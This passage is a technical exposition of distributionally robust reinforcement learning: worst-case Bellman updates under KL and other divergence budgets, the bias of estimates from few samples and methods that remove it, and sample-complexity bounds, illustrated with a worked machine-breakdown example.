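### One budget for all actions in a state

Under s-rectangularity the actions in a state share a divergence budget κ, so step 3 cannot treat each pair on its own. For a fixed policy the change is small. All the actions in a state use the same λ, and for KL the update becomes

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) r(s,a) + sup over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ Σ_a log E0[ exp(−γ π(a|s) V/λ) ] − λκ }

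where E0 averages over the next states of action a. This is still a search over one number. The policy's probabilities now appear inside the exponent, so the adversary distorts the dynamics most where the policy acts most often.

Suppose a state has two actions, each leading to a next state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and let the adversary's budget κ be 0.2. If the policy always picks the same action, the adversary uses the whole budget on that action and lowers its mean from 9 to 6.68. If the policy picks each action half the time, the adversary's best choice is to split the budget equally, which lowers the mean to 7.43.

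Finding the best policy is harder because the policy and the adversary's choice of dynamics must be computed together. Ho and colleagues first swap the order of the maximum and the minimum, so that the decision maker takes the action with the highest value after the adversary has chosen the dynamics. The adversary therefore chooses dynamics that make this highest value as low as the divergence budget κ allows. Their algorithm finds the lowest achievable level β by bisection. For each trial β, it computes the smallest divergence that brings each action's value down to β and adds these divergences up. If the total is within κ, β is achievable and the next trial is lower; otherwise, the next trial is higher.

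In the two-action example, leaving out rewards and discounting, lowering one action's mean to 8 requires a divergence of 0.044. Lowering both means to 8 requires 0.089, which is within the budget of 0.2. Lowering both to 7 requires 0.307, which exceeds the budget. A level of 7.5 requires 0.185, which is within the budget, but 7.25 requires 0.243, which exceeds it. Further trials converge to 7.43.

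Finding the smallest divergence that brings an action's value down to β is a projection onto the probability simplex, the set of all probability distributions over next states. The problem has one unknown per next state, but duality again reduces these to two, one for the limit on the mean and one for total probability. For KL only one remains, and the problem is to maximise −αβ − log E0[exp(−αb)] over α ≥ 0, where b is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Here α plays the role of 1/λ in the earlier KL formula, which gives the lowest mean for a given divergence rather than the smallest divergence for a given mean.

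Ho and colleagues solve the projection differently for each of four divergences. One of these, the Burg entropy, is KL with the two distributions swapped. The running times below omit factors that depend on the required accuracy.

| Divergence | How the projection works | Time per projection | Time to update all states | Best earlier result for the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | bisection on one variable | S | S²A log A | ℓ²S²A at the ℓ-th update |
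| Burg entropy | bisection on one variable | S | S²A log A | no polynomial guarantee |
| Variation distance | sorting and binary search, exact | S log S | S²A log S | the same |
| Chi-square | sorting, then S + 1 small quadratic problems, exact | S log S | S²A log S | S^4.5 A |

Even an ordinary Bellman update has to read S²A transition probabilities, so robustness adds only a logarithmic factor.

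They timed their code against MOSEK, a commercial solver, on 50 randomly generated problems of each size. For a KL projection with 1,000 next states, their algorithm took 0.20 milliseconds and MOSEK took 48 milliseconds. A full KL update with 300 states and 300 actions took 0.18 seconds, compared with about 3.6 minutes for MOSEK. The advantage was smaller with chi-square, where the same update took 26 milliseconds, compared with 1.9 seconds for MOSEK. An existing first-order method for KL needs more computation per update as the iteration goes on. It was about 8 times slower than their algorithm at the third update and more than 20 times slower at the fifth.

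These problems had dense, uniformly random transition probabilities, so the ratios could differ in a model where each state leads to only a few others. All the times are for a single update that looks for the best policy, while evaluating a fixed policy skips the search over β.

### One budget for the whole trajectory

All the sets so far give the adversary a new budget at every step. Another option is to put one limit on how far the distribution of entire trajectories may move from the nominal one. With a KL limit of ε, the formula for the worst mean applies directly to returns, and there is no Bellman equation to solve. The analyst simulates M trajectories under the policy and the nominal dynamics, records their discounted returns G_1 to G_M, and computes

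sup over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log[ (1/M) Σ_i exp(−G_i/λ) ] − λε }

This doesn't require a list of states or the ability to restart the simulator from a chosen state. The trajectories only have to be long enough that the remaining discounted rewards are negligible. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the discounted rewards after step 100 add up to less than 0.001.

For the machine we can work out the exact answer. A machine that runs for K steps returns 10 × (1 − 0.9^K), and K equals k with probability 0.1 × 0.9^(k−1). The return has mean 5.26 and standard deviation 2.73. For a small budget the worst mean is approximately the mean minus √(2ε) standard deviations, which at ε = 0.1 gives

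5.26 − 2.73 × √0.2 = 4.04

The exact figure is 4.06, at λ = 5.9. A budget of 0.1 therefore lowers the value by 1.2 if it covers the whole trajectory and by 2.24 if it applies at every step.

The adversary with a per-step budget sets the break probability to 0.257 at every step. The adversary with a trajectory budget sets it to 0.185 at the first step, 0.153 at the fifth and 0.127 at the eleventh, and the probability keeps falling towards 0.1. This adversary uses most of its budget early because an early breakdown loses more discounted reward than a late one.

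The chain rule for KL divergence puts the two kinds of budget on the same scale. The divergence between two distributions over trajectories is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, where the expectation is under the altered dynamics:

D(trajectories) = E[ Σ_t D(step t) ]

Under the per-step worst kernel, the machine runs for 1/0.257 = 3.9 steps on average. Each of these steps uses a divergence of 0.1, and steps after the machine breaks use none, so the kernel uses a trajectory budget of about 0.39. An adversary with the same budget that could also vary the break probability over time could lower the mean return to 2.96, slightly below 3.02.

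The right budget depends on what might be wrong with the model. Suppose the real break probability is 0.2 at every step. The divergence per step is 0.044, well inside the per-step ball of radius 0.1. Over a trajectory it adds up to 0.044/0.2 = 0.22, which is outside a trajectory ball of radius 0.1, and the machine's real value of 3.57 is below that ball's worst case of 4.06. A fixed trajectory budget is even more restrictive for longer tasks. Spread evenly over 1,000 steps, a budget of 0.1 allows a divergence of only 0.0001 per step. The per-step set is therefore safer when one wrong parameter affects every step, while a trajectory budget fits better when departures from the model are occasional.

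If the policy is random, reweighting whole trajectories also changes how often the policy picks each action, which no change in the dynamics could do. The formula then gives a lower bound on the worst case over dynamics alone. The same is true if the starting state is random.

### Worst-case means as risk measures

A risk measure turns the distribution of a random return into a single number, usually one that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Several well-known risk measures are equal to worst-case means.

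The entropic value at risk at level α is the lowest mean among all distributions within KL divergence log(1/α) of the nominal one, as Grand-Clément notes. The machine's trajectory value of 4.06 is thus its entropic value at risk at level exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.905.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of returns. It is also the lowest mean over all reweightings that multiply no trajectory's probability by more than 1/α. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, use this equivalence to interpret CVaR as an expected cost under the worst modelling errors within an error budget. For the machine, CVaR at level 0.905 is 4.81. At level 0.1 it is 1, because one machine in ten breaks after its first step. At any level, CVaR is at least as high as the entropic value at risk, because a reweighting that multiplies no probability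 by more than 1/α has a KL divergence of at most log(1/α) and so lies inside the corresponding KL ball.

The penalised form also has a counterpart, the entropic risk measure. If the adversary is penalised by λ per unit of trajectory divergence, the worst-case value is −λ log E0[exp(−G/λ)]. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes*, proves that, for entire decision problems, minimising the expected exponential of total cost under known dynamics is equivalent to minimising the worst-case expected cost with a KL penalty on departures from those dynamics.

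This case has a recursion because, by the chain rule, the penalty on the trajectory is the expected sum of the penalties on the steps, so the adversary can decide one step at a time. According to *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), entropic risk is the only non-linear measure of the return that can be computed by dynamic programming in this way. In a discounted problem, however, the chain rule leaves the penalty undiscounted while later rewards are discounted. The penalised MDP with a discounted penalty instead penalises later distortions less, and the two formulations agree only when γ = 1.

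Per-step uncertainty sets instead correspond to applying a risk measure to the next state's value at each step. Osogami shows that minimising certain iterated risk measures is equivalent to solving a robust MDP. For a KL ball of radius δ at every state-action pair, the risk measure applied at each step is the entropic value at risk at level exp(−δ). *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) connects penalised robust MDPs with risk-sensitive ones in infinite-horizon discounted problems, and recommends the penalised version when no uncertainty set is specified.

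Grand-Clément points out that the result of the iterated construction can depend on when the uncertainty resolves, not only on the distribution of the return. Suppose a single random draw, made just before the machine starts, fixes how long it will run. The return has the same nominal distribution as when the lifetime unfolds step by step, but the adversary can interfere only once. With a radius of 0.1 on that draw, the robust value is 4.06, compared with 3.02 when the adversary has a radius of 0.1 at each step. A robust value therefore depends on how finely the model divides time, and halving the time step without adjusting δ makes the adversary stronger.

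### Reweighting simulation output

Trajectory budgets are common in finance, where firms simulate many price paths and want to know how much the average loss depends on the model. *Non-Parametric Robust Model Risk Measurement with Path-Dependent Loss Functions* (2019) credits the approach to Glasserman and Xu, who proposed in 2014 to search for the worst model within a given KL divergence of a reference model, without restricting the alternatives to a parametric family. The 2019 paper extends the method to other f-divergences and to losses that depend on the whole path.

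*Environmental CVA with KL-Robust Wrong-Way Risk* (2026) applies this method to the expected loss from a trading partner's default. In its baseline simulation, the time of default is independent of how much the partner owes, but defaults may come when the debt is large. Reweighting the simulation toward larger or smaller losses gives an upper or lower bound on the expected loss, with no new simulation. The paper also uses Pinsker's inequality to show that a KL budget of ε can change the probability of any event by at most √(ε/2), which is 0.22 for ε = 0.1. In the machine example, the probability of a breakdown at the first step rises by 0.085.

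### When too few trajectories carry the weight

Reweighting cannot create outcomes that the simulation never produced. As the budget grows, more of the weight falls on the few trajectories with the lowest returns, so the estimate increasingly depends on them. A common measure of this concentration is the effective sample size, 1/Σ w_i², where the weights w_i sum to one. It equals M when all M weights are equal and 1 when a single trajectory has all the weight.

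An adversary that uses its whole budget ε leaves an effective sample size of at most M exp(−ε), whatever the distribution of returns. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights, Σ w_i log(M w_i), is at most log(M Σ w_i²). When returns are normally distributed, the effective sample size is close to M exp(−2ε) in large samples.

| Trajectory budget ε | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
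|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible effective share of the sample | 90% | 37% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Effective share for normal returns | 82% | 14% | 0.25% | 0.005% |

For the machine with ε = 0.1, the share is about 83%, so 1,000 trajectories have an effective sample size of about 830. With ε = 5 and normally distributed returns, a million trajectories would have an effective sample size of only about 45.

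*Measuring Model Risk* (2013) classes a KL ball as pathological once it is large enough to put all the weight on the worst outcome. In a sample of M trajectories with a single lowest return, this happens when the radius ε reaches log M, and the formula then gives that lowest return. For 1,000 trajectories, this limit is about 6.9.

The effective sample size can be large even when the sample is missing important outcomes. If the owner draws only 20 next states for the running machine, there is a 12% chance that none of them is a breakdown. All the weights are then equal, so the effective sample size is 20, the maximum, and the estimated robust value is 10, the value of a machine that never breaks.

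The Bellman recursion works better for long tasks than reweighting whole trajectories. With a radius of 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps, the adversary can build up a trajectory divergence of 10. At that divergence, reweighting whole trajectories would take at least 22,000 trajectories to reach an effective sample size of one. The recursion reweights only next states, with a divergence of 0.01 at each step, so up to 99% of the samples for each state-action pair remain effective.

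## Why are estimates from few samples too optimistic, and how is the bias removed?

A worst-case mean computed from a small batch of samples, rather than from the nominal distribution itself, is too high on average. An ordinary sample mean has no such bias at any sample size.

### Where the bias comes from

For fixed λ and η, the dual objective is the average of a known function of V under the nominal distribution P0, so it is linear in P0 and its sample version is unbiased. The worst mean is the maximum of these linear functions over all λ and η, so it is convex in P0. Since the empirical distribution averages to P0, Jensen's inequality implies that the plug-in estimate is on average at least the worst mean around P0.

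The search tunes λ and η to the same samples that it then uses for the estimate. The λ and η that are best for P0 would give an estimate that is correct on average, but the search always finds a pair that scores at least as well on the sample.

Convexity also implies that the expected estimate never rises as N grows. Leaving out each of the N samples in turn gives N batches of N − 1 samples, and their empirical distributions average to that of the full batch. By convexity, the full-batch estimate is at most the average of the N smaller-batch estimates.

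Take the earlier example, with a next state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and a KL radius of 0.1. With one sample, the empirical distribution puts all its probability on one next state, and the ball around it contains no other distribution. The estimate is the value of that next state, which averages 9.0. With two samples, there are three cases:

- Both are good, with probability 0.81, and the estimate is 10.
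- Both are bad, with probability 0.01, and the estimate is 0.
- There is one of each, with probability 0.18. The adversary raises the bad-outcome probability from 0.5 to 0.72, and the estimate is 2.80.

The expected estimate is 0.81 × 10 + 0.18 × 2.80 = 8.60, while the true worst mean is 7.43.

| Samples N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 100 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected estimate of the worst mean | 9.00 | 8.60 | 8.28 | 7.96 | 7.68 | 7.45 | 7.43 |
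| Machine's value, learned with N fresh samples per update | 5.26 | 4.43 | 3.93 | 3.53 | 3.24 | 3.04 | 3.02 |

A single estimate can still be too low. With 16 samples, nearly half of all estimates are 7.06 or lower. The average is too high mainly because 19% of the batches contain no bad outcome, and those give an estimate of 10.

In large samples, the bias usually shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the random error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. At N = 100, the bias in the example is 0.02, while the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.47. When the bad outcome is rarer, it takes more samples to make the bias small. If its probability is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the nominal mean is 9.99 and the worst mean is 9.63, but estimates from 100 samples average 9.92. Most of the drop from the nominal mean to the worst mean is missing from these estimates because nine batches in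 ten contain no bad outcome.

### Why the bias matters more in incremental learning

Many reinforcement learning methods do not store a batch. They adjust a table of values slightly after each observed transition and then discard the observation. Temporal-difference learning, which evaluates a fixed policy, makes this update after moving from s to s′ with reward r:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

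Here α is a small step size. Q-learning looks for the best policy in a similar way, but it keeps a value Q(s,a) for each state-action pair and uses the highest Q at s′ in place of V(s′). Both methods work because r + γV(s′) is right on average, so its random errors cancel over many small steps. A bias would not cancel, because it pushes every update in the same direction.

The robust version replaces V(s′) with the worst mean. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that estimating the worst mean from one sample returns V(s′) itself, so the update is the same as the ordinary one. The method then learns the nominal value, however large the radius is. For the machine, it would converge to 5.26 instead of 3.02.

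Drawing a fresh batch of N samples for every update helps only partly. If the step sizes shrink suitably, the values converge to the fixed point of the average update. For any V, the average update is at or above the robust Bellman operator, so its fixed point is at or above the robust value. The last row of the table shows these limits for the machine. With two samples per update, the learned value is 4.43, and further updates do not bring it closer to the robust value of 3.02.

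The remedies below come from papers mostly about finding the best policy. Evaluating a fixed policy instead requires replacing the highest action value at the next state with the average action value under that policy.

### Making the batches large enough

The simplest remedy is to accept some bias and choose a batch large enough to make it harmless. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, analyse this for KL balls. Each update draws n₀ next states for every state-action pair, solves the dual on them, takes a small step and discards the batch. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error after k₀ updates is at most

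1/((1 − γ)³ k₀) + 1/(p_min³ (1 − γ)² n₀) + 1/(p_min (1 − γ)^2.5 √(n₀k₀))

The middle term comes from the bias, and more updates do not reduce it. To reach an error of ε, both the batch size and the number of updates must grow in proportion to 1/ε.

The bound is conservative. For γ = 0.9 and p_min = 0.1, its middle term is 100,000/n₀, although 100 samples per update were enough to bring the machine's value within 0.02. The proof also requires a radius below p_min/24, which is 0.004 for the machine.

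The same paper has a second algorithm, which divides the run into epochs and needs a large batch only at the start of each one. It uses that batch to estimate the robust update at the current table of values, which becomes the reference table. During the epoch, it uses each small batch to estimate only the difference between the update at the latest table and the update at the reference table. It computes both updates from the same samples, so most of their errors cancel when the two tables are close. Each epoch halves the error bound. The large batch grows fourfold from one epoch to the next, while the small batches stay the same size.

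### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias instead of making it small. It estimates how much the plug-in estimate would change if the sample size doubled, doubled again, and so on without end. A random draw decides which of these doublings to examine. For one state-action pair, the steps are:

1. Draw a level n = 0, 1, 2, … with probability p_n = g(1 − g)^n, where g is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance.
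2. Draw 2^(n+1) next states from the simulator.
3. Compute the plug-in worst mean on the full batch and on each of its two halves. Let Δ be the full-batch estimate minus the average of the two half-batch estimates.
4. Return V(s′₁) + Δ/p_n, where s′₁ is the first next state drawn.

To see why this is unbiased, let e_n be the expected plug-in estimate from 2^n samples. At level n, the average of Δ is e_(n+1) − e_n. Dividing by p_n cancels the probability of drawing that level, so the correction averages to

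(e₁ − e₀) + (e₂ − e₁) + (e₃ − e₂) + …

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the true worst mean minus e₀. The average of V(s′₁) is e₀, so the total is the true worst mean. In the example, the expected estimates fall from 9.00 to 8.60, 8.28, 7.96 and eventually 7.43, and the correction adds up these drops.

A single estimate can be far off. Suppose g is 5/8, the level is 0, and the two samples are one good and one bad. The full-batch estimate is 2.80 and the two halves average 5, so Δ is −2.20 and the correction is −2.20/0.625 = −3.52. If the bad sample came first, the method returns −3.52, although no next state is worth less than 0. Small step sizes average out such errors.

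The expected number of samples and the variance are both finite only if g lies between 1/2 and 3/4. The batch size doubles with each level, while the probability of reaching the level is multiplied by 1 − g. The expected number of samples is therefore finite only if 1 − g is below 1/2, and it then equals 2g/(2g − 1). Sampling errors in the full batch and in its halves largely cancel, so Δ typically halves with each level and its square falls by a factor of four. After the division by p_n, the variance is finite only if 1 − g is above 1/4.

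Liu and coauthors, who introduced this estimator to robust Q-learning in 2022, chose g below 1/2, so each update needed infinitely many samples on average. In a 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues moved g to between 1/2 and 3/4 and suggested 5/8, at which a pair needs five next states per update on average. They compared the two versions on an inventory problem with a KL radius of 0.5, using 300 runs of each. Their version had a smaller error for the same number of samples, and its error fell roughly as one over the square root of that number. The older version's error curve had visible jumps where an update drew a very large batch.

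Even with g = 5/8, the batch size has infinite variance. About one estimate in 6,800 needs 1,024 samples or more, so a sweep over 100,000 state-action pairs has about 15 such estimates. Each estimate also requires solving the dual three times. The proof that the estimator is unbiased assumes 1 − exp(−δ) ≤ p_min/2, which holds for the machine only when the radius δ is at most 0.051. Wang and colleagues conjecture that their sample bounds hold without this restriction.

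Roch, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, extend the approach to problems that measure long-run reward per step instead of a discounted sum. They use a weighted multilevel estimator, with versions for KL and chi-square, and prove that it has less bias than the standard one.

### Learning the dual variables alongside the values

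The bias arises because the search fits the dual variables to only a few samples. Another remedy is to store the dual variables from one update to the next and adjust them gradually, so that they reflect many samples.

Liang and colleagues do this for a family of divergences that includes chi-square and has KL as a limiting case. For chi-square, the worst mean is the highest value over c of

c − √( (1 + δ) E0[ max(c − V, 0)² ] )

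One sample is not enough here even if c is already right, because the average is inside a square root. The algorithm therefore also stores two running averages for each state-action pair: A, which estimates the average of max(c − V, 0)², and B, which estimates the average of max(c − V, 0). After each observed transition to s′, it updates four numbers:

- A ← A + ζ₁ [ max(c − V(s′), 0)² − A ]
- B ← B + ζ₁ [ max(c − V(s′), 0) − B ]
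- c ← c + ζ₂ [ 1 − √(1 + δ) B/√A ]
- Q ← Q + ζ₃ [ r + γ(c − √((1 + δ)A)) − Q ]

The bracket in the third line is the slope of the objective with respect to c, so the updates move c towards the value that maximises the objective. The step sizes shrink at different rates (in the experiments, roughly as t^−0.6 for ζ₁, t^−0.8 for ζ₂ and 1/t for ζ₃), so the averages A and B adapt fastest, followed by c and then Q. In the limit, each quantity behaves as if the faster ones had already converged.

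This method learns from one continuous trajectory, so it doesn't need a simulator that can restart from a chosen state. The trajectory must keep returning to every state-action pair. Liang and colleagues prove that the estimated values converge to the correct values with probability 1, but they do not prove a convergence rate.

In a test of the algorithm on a small grid, a robot walks to a goal beside water while wind pushes it in a random direction half of the time. Averaged over 100 runs, the algorithm's estimate of the robust value approached the exact value about as fast as the estimate from a method that estimates all the transition probabilities. The estimate from the multilevel method of Liu and coauthors converged more slowly and stayed far from the exact value.

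### Fresh samples for the penalised form

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation*, Yang and colleagues use the penalised form, which fixes λ and leaves only η to find. One sampled next state then gives an unbiased estimate of the objective's slope with respect to η. For chi-square, this estimate is 1 − max(η + 2λ − V(s′), 0)/(2λ).

Their algorithm has two nested loops. For each state-action pair, the inner loop starts from η = 0 and takes T′ ascent steps, each using a newly sampled next state. The outer loop then samples one more next state and uses it and the η just found to make one small update to Q.

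The extra draw reverses the direction of the bias. The η in the update does not depend on the sample used to evaluate it, so the update is right on average for that η. Any η gives a lower bound on the penalised value, so stopping the search for the best η early makes the update too low on average. In the 10-or-0 example with a chi-square penalty of λ = 4.74, the best η is 9 and the penalised value is 8.53. If the inner loop stops at η = 6, the average update uses 8.05 instead.

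The method needs many samples. The bound on the inner error falls only as 1/√T′, where T′ is the number of inner steps, and the outer error falls at the same rate in the number of outer steps. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε² steps in each loop, or 1/ε⁴ samples altogether. In the paper's experiments on a ten-state chain, 10 inner steps gave clearly worse values than 100.

A second algorithm in the paper drops the inner loop and learns from one trajectory. After each transition, it takes one step in η and a smaller one in Q. The error after T transitions is of order T^(−1/3) if the objective curves downward enough around its best η and the trajectory visits all state-action pairs regularly. Yang and colleagues show that chi-square satisfies the curvature condition. The experiments confirmed the importance of regular visits, as the learned values were much less accurate when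 the policy that generated the data almost never chose one of the two actions.

### Replacing the worst mean by a mean and a variance

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, avoid the dual altogether. They start from an expansion that Lam published in 2016. For a small KL radius,

worst mean ≈ E0[V] − √(2δ Var0(V))

with an error of order δ. The formula is exact when V is normally distributed. In the 10-or-0 example it can be compared with the exact worst mean:

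| KL radius δ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 8.58 | 7.66 | 6.00 |
| Exact worst mean | 8.55 | 7.43 | 5.05 |

The expansion is too high here because it ignores the skew from the rare large loss. With a rare large gain, it is too low. If the next state is worth 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, the worst mean at δ = 0.1 is 0.01, while the expansion gives −0.34, which is below every possible value.

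The right-hand side is also the short chi-square formula with a radius of 2δ, so it is the exact worst mean for that chi-square ball unless some next state's value is more than 1/√(2δ) standard deviations above the mean. At δ = 0.1 this limit is 2.24 standard deviations. The rare gain is 3 standard deviations above its mean, so the formula fails there.

The variance is still not linear in P0, so a one-sample version of the formula would be biased. But the variance is the average of V² minus the square of the average of V, and one sample gives an unbiased estimate of each of these two averages. The algorithm, Mean-Variance Stochastic Approximation (MVSA), stores a running average m₁ of V(s′) and a running average m₂ of V(s′)² for each state-action pair. In each round it draws one next state per pair and updates three numbers:

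- m₁ ← m₁ + β [ V(s′) − m₁ ]
- m₂ ← m₂ + β [ V(s′)² − m₂ ]
- Q ← Q + α [ r + γm₁ − γ√(2δ) √(m₂ − m₁² + κ) − Q ]

The step size α shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, and β shrinks more slowly so that the two averages can track Q as it changes. The small constant κ, such as 0.000001, keeps the square root smooth when the variance is zero, as with the broken machine.

#### When the approximate equation has a solution

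Changing every value by at most c changes the mean by at most c, and the standard deviation also by at most c. The approximate Bellman operator is therefore a contraction if

γ(1 + √(2δ)) < 1

This condition is strict, allowing a radius of up to 0.09 at γ = 0.7, 0.006 at γ = 0.9 and only 0.00005 at γ = 0.99. When it holds, the solution of the approximate equation differs from the exact robust values by at most γδ/(1 − γ) times the gap between its own highest and lowest values.

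The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The machine, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, is far from meeting it, yet its approximate equation still has a solution, 3.22, while the exact solution is 3.02. Wang and Zhang also regard the condition as conservative. They solved the exact and approximate equations for an inventory problem, with radii δ from 0.01 to 0.5 and discount factors of 0.7 and 0.9. The difference between the solutions grew roughly in proportion to δ, even where the condition failed.

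#### The central limit theorem

After n rounds, the difference between Q and the approximate solution, multiplied by √n, is approximately normally distributed, with a covariance that Wang and Zhang give explicitly. The error therefore falls as 1/√n when each round uses one sample per state-action pair. The theorem requires a single best action in every state, because the maximum over tied actions is not normally distributed. Evaluating a fixed policy involves no maximum over actions.

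In the inventory experiment, with δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, the error fell as n^−0.49. In 1,000 runs of the algorithm, each lasting 20,000 rounds, the result fell inside the region that should contain it 95% of the time in only 92.8% of runs. That shortfall is about three times the standard error for 1,000 runs, so the normal approximation was still slightly off.

These regions are not yet usable as confidence intervals for the robust value. Computing an interval in practice requires a covariance estimate suited to the algorithm, which Wang and Zhang leave to later work. The interval would also be centred on the approximate solution, so for the machine it would shrink around 3.22 and eventually exclude the robust value of 3.02.

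### Choosing between the remedies

In the table, n is the total number of samples for a fixed model, and the rates leave out logarithms.

| Method | Sampling access | Next states per pair and update | Proved error rate | What remains approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large batches | simulator | about 1/ε | n^(−1/2) | bias of order 1/(batch size) |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo | simulator | random, 5 on average at g = 5/8 | n^(−1/2), with n the expected number | nothing |
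| Three time scales | one trajectory | 1 | convergence without a rate | nothing |
| Nested loops | simulator | T′ + 1 | n^(−1/4) | penalty in place of a radius |
| Two time scales, penalised form | one trajectory | 1 | n^(−1/3) | penalty in place of a radius |
| MVSA | simulator | 1 | n^(−1/2) | error of order δ |

For evaluating one finished policy with a simulator, the plain plug-in method is often good enough. With a few hundred stored next states per state-action pair, its bias is well below the sampling noise, unless the damaging next states are so rare that the batch is likely to miss them. The other methods are useful when the samples don't fit in memory. Without a simulator that can restart from any state, only the two single-trajectory methods apply. Of these, only the three-time-scale method works with a fixed radius, and it has no proved convergence rate. MVSA is the simplest to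 run, but its error of order δ does not shrink with more data, so it suits small radii and values without a long tail of rare losses.

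## How many nominal samples are needed?

Sample complexity is the number of draws from a generative model needed to keep the error below a chosen ε in every state, with a chosen probability such as 95%. An upper bound is a number of samples that always suffices, and a lower bound is a number below which every method fails on some model.

Most published bounds guarantee that an algorithm searching for the best robust policy returns one whose robust value is within ε of the highest possible. Evaluating a given policy instead requires a bound on the difference between the plug-in estimate V̂ and the policy's true robust value V.

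By the same contraction argument as before, this difference is at most e/(1 − γ), where e is the largest error one sampled update makes when applied to V. Since V does not depend on the samples, e is an ordinary sampling error. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si, 2025) uses this bound for the value of the best policy. Wang and colleagues give a sharper bound for any fixed policy, which weights the error at each state by the discounted number of visits to that state under the worst-case dynamics. With a KL radius of 0.1, the running machine gets 3.02 such visits, compared with the 10 used in the cruder bound.

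Bounds on policy search are still a reasonable guide to evaluation. Wang and colleagues get their upper bounds by adding the evaluation errors of the best policy and the returned policy, plus a small planning error. The lower bounds typically rest on two models that look alike in a small sample but have different best policies. Evaluating each of those two policies to within ε/2 and keeping the one with the higher estimate would give a policy within ε of the best. So evaluation needs at least as many samples per state-action pair as the lower bound, up to a constant factor.

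### Why rare outcomes matter

An outcome with probability 0.001 is missing from 1,000 samples with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. About 3,000 samples reduce that probability to 5%. If 100,000 state-action pairs each have such an outcome, seeing all of them with probability 95% takes about 14,500 samples per pair. The logarithms in the bounds come from this requirement to cover every pair with high probability.

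How much a missing outcome matters depends on the divergence. The table gives the highest probability that an adversary with radius 0.1 can assign to the worse of two outcomes.

| Nominal probability | KL | Chi-square | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.257 | 0.195 | 0.200 |
| 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.011 | 0.101 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 0.0003 | 0.100 |

Under chi-square, the adversary can add at most about √(δp) to a small probability p. An outcome rare enough to be missing from N samples has p of around 1/N, so missing it changes the estimated worst-case value by about √(δ/N) times the range of values. This error is no worse than ordinary sampling error, which also shrinks as 1/√N.

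Under KL, the error from missing a rare outcome shrinks far more slowly as N grows. Suppose outcomes are worth 10 or 0, and the bad one has probability 1/N. A sample of size N misses the bad outcome 37% of the time. When it does, the estimate is too high by 0.37 at N = 1,000 and by 0.12 at N = 1,000,000. This is why p_min, the smallest positive nominal transition probability, appears in KL bounds. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, with no lower bound on the nominal probabilities, the error can fall as slowly as N^(−1/β) for any β of at least 2.

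### Total variation and chi-square

For the ordinary, non-robust problem with rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed is known up to constants and logarithms:

SA/((1 − γ)³ε²)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is a million samples per state-action pair. Such figures are useful only for comparisons because they omit constants.

One might expect robustness to add to this cost. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, show that it depends on the divergence. For total variation, they prove that the best robust policy requires

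SA/((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, δ} ε²)

samples, with an upper and a lower bound that match up to logarithms. This never exceeds the ordinary rate. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.5, it is 50 times smaller.

A strong adversary makes estimation easier because it reduces the differences between states' values. At every step, it can send the system to the worst state with probability δ, so the robust values of any two states differ by at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). This bound is about 2 in this example, whereas values in the ordinary problem can differ by up to 100. When all next states have similar values, an error in the transition probabilities has little effect on the estimated value.

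This result depends on Shi and colleagues' definition of the ball, which includes every distribution over the S states within the given distance, even those that reach states with no nominal probability. The lowest value is then the lowest in the whole model, so finding it doesn't require sampling a rare transition. If the ball contains only distributions on the nominal support, as in the definition used so far, the number of samples needed again depends on p_min. For example, with outcomes worth 10 and 0 and a bad-outcome probability of 0.001, the worst mean at δ = 0.1 is 8.99, but the estimate is 10 if the bad outcome never appears in the sample.

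For chi-square, Shi and colleagues prove that

SA(1 + δ)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

samples suffice at any radius. When δ is around 1, their lower bound has the same form, so the robust problem really is harder there, by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 it takes around 100 times as many samples as the ordinary problem.

If a failure has a small nominal probability p, the sampling error in p is about √(p/N), which is tiny for rare failures. The adversary raises the probability to roughly p + √(δp), and the sampling error in that value is about ½√(δ/N), however small p is. With p = 0.0001 and δ = 1, the adversary magnifies the error about 50-fold.

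### KL

Early upper bounds for KL divergence contained the factor exp(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 22,000 at γ = 0.9 and has 44 digits at γ = 0.99. Yang and colleagues replaced this factor with 1/p_min² in 2022, but their bound still grew with the square of the number of states. Shi and Chi (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, reduced the bound to SA/(p_min(1 − γ)⁴δ²ε²). Their bound goes to infinity as δ shrinks to zero, even though the problem then becomes the ordinary non-robust one. Li and colleagues removed the δ² factor in 2025.

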